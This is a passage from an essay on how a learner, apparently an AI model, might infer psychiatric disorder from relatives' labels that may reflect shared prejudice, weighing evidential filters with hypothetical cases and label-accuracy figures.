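The first percentage is the probability that she wants company, after ten relatives have said she does, for the learner that allows for a shared prejudice. The second is the same probability for the learner that doesn't. Only the second learner would fill her house with guests. A visit she can refuse is tolerable whether or not she wants company. It also produces evidence, because Anna would be delighted to see friends who came to her, whereas Ruth would probably be waiting for them to leave.

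Psychiatrists already postpone judgments in this way. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tests whether models can choose between diagnosing a patient, asking for more information and abstaining. Two psychiatrists read 1,048 cases and agreed in 90.4 per cent of them about whether there was enough information for a diagnosis, though high agreement is easier to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. Delay can also do harm, because a man in a manic episode may spend his savings while the learner waits for more evidence.

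### The case for a filter and the case against it

Using a criterion can be justified even if no theory of disorder is correct, provided the filter's errors differ enough from the community's. If the filter kept half of the labels on disapproved choices, instead of 80 per cent, the share of labels that are right would rise from 41 per cent before filtering to 55 per cent after it. A criterion can produce this difference in errors by requiring people to give reasons for their labels. Without one, Ruth's relatives can simply call her ill. If they have to name an ability she has lost, or something she has tried and failed to get, the learner can compare their claim with her messages, her purchases and what she says herself. Anna's relatives could easily meet this requirement.

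But people who disapprove strongly will often find the failure they are looking for, as Cartwright and the Soviet psychiatrists did. If a community finds dysfunction in disapproved conduct more readily than in real mistakes, and keeps 95 per cent of the labels on that conduct, only 40 per cent of the labels that pass will be correct. The filter would then make the labels slightly less accurate, while everyone may trust them more because they have passed a test.

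The learner might not notice that its filter isn't blind. The community's original filter passes 147 of the 194 labels, or 76 per cent. A blind filter would pass the same share if 93 per cent of the labels were correct, so a learner that wrongly believed its filter was blind would conclude that the community rarely applies a false label. To discover its mistake, it would need some disapproved choices whose soundness it had established by other means, and these are the hardest to verify.

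The objection is strongest when the filter relies on opinions about Ruth from people who share her relatives' values, or from models that learned from such people. It is much weaker when the filter uses other evidence, such as Martin asking his wife to take away the stove knobs, or David accepting his medicine once he believed it was safe. With a goal-based criterion, the learner can see why these facts matter, and neither fact depends on whether anyone disapproves of checking stoves or refusing drugs. For Ruth, the comparable evidence would be what she does when company is easy to have and nobody is watching.
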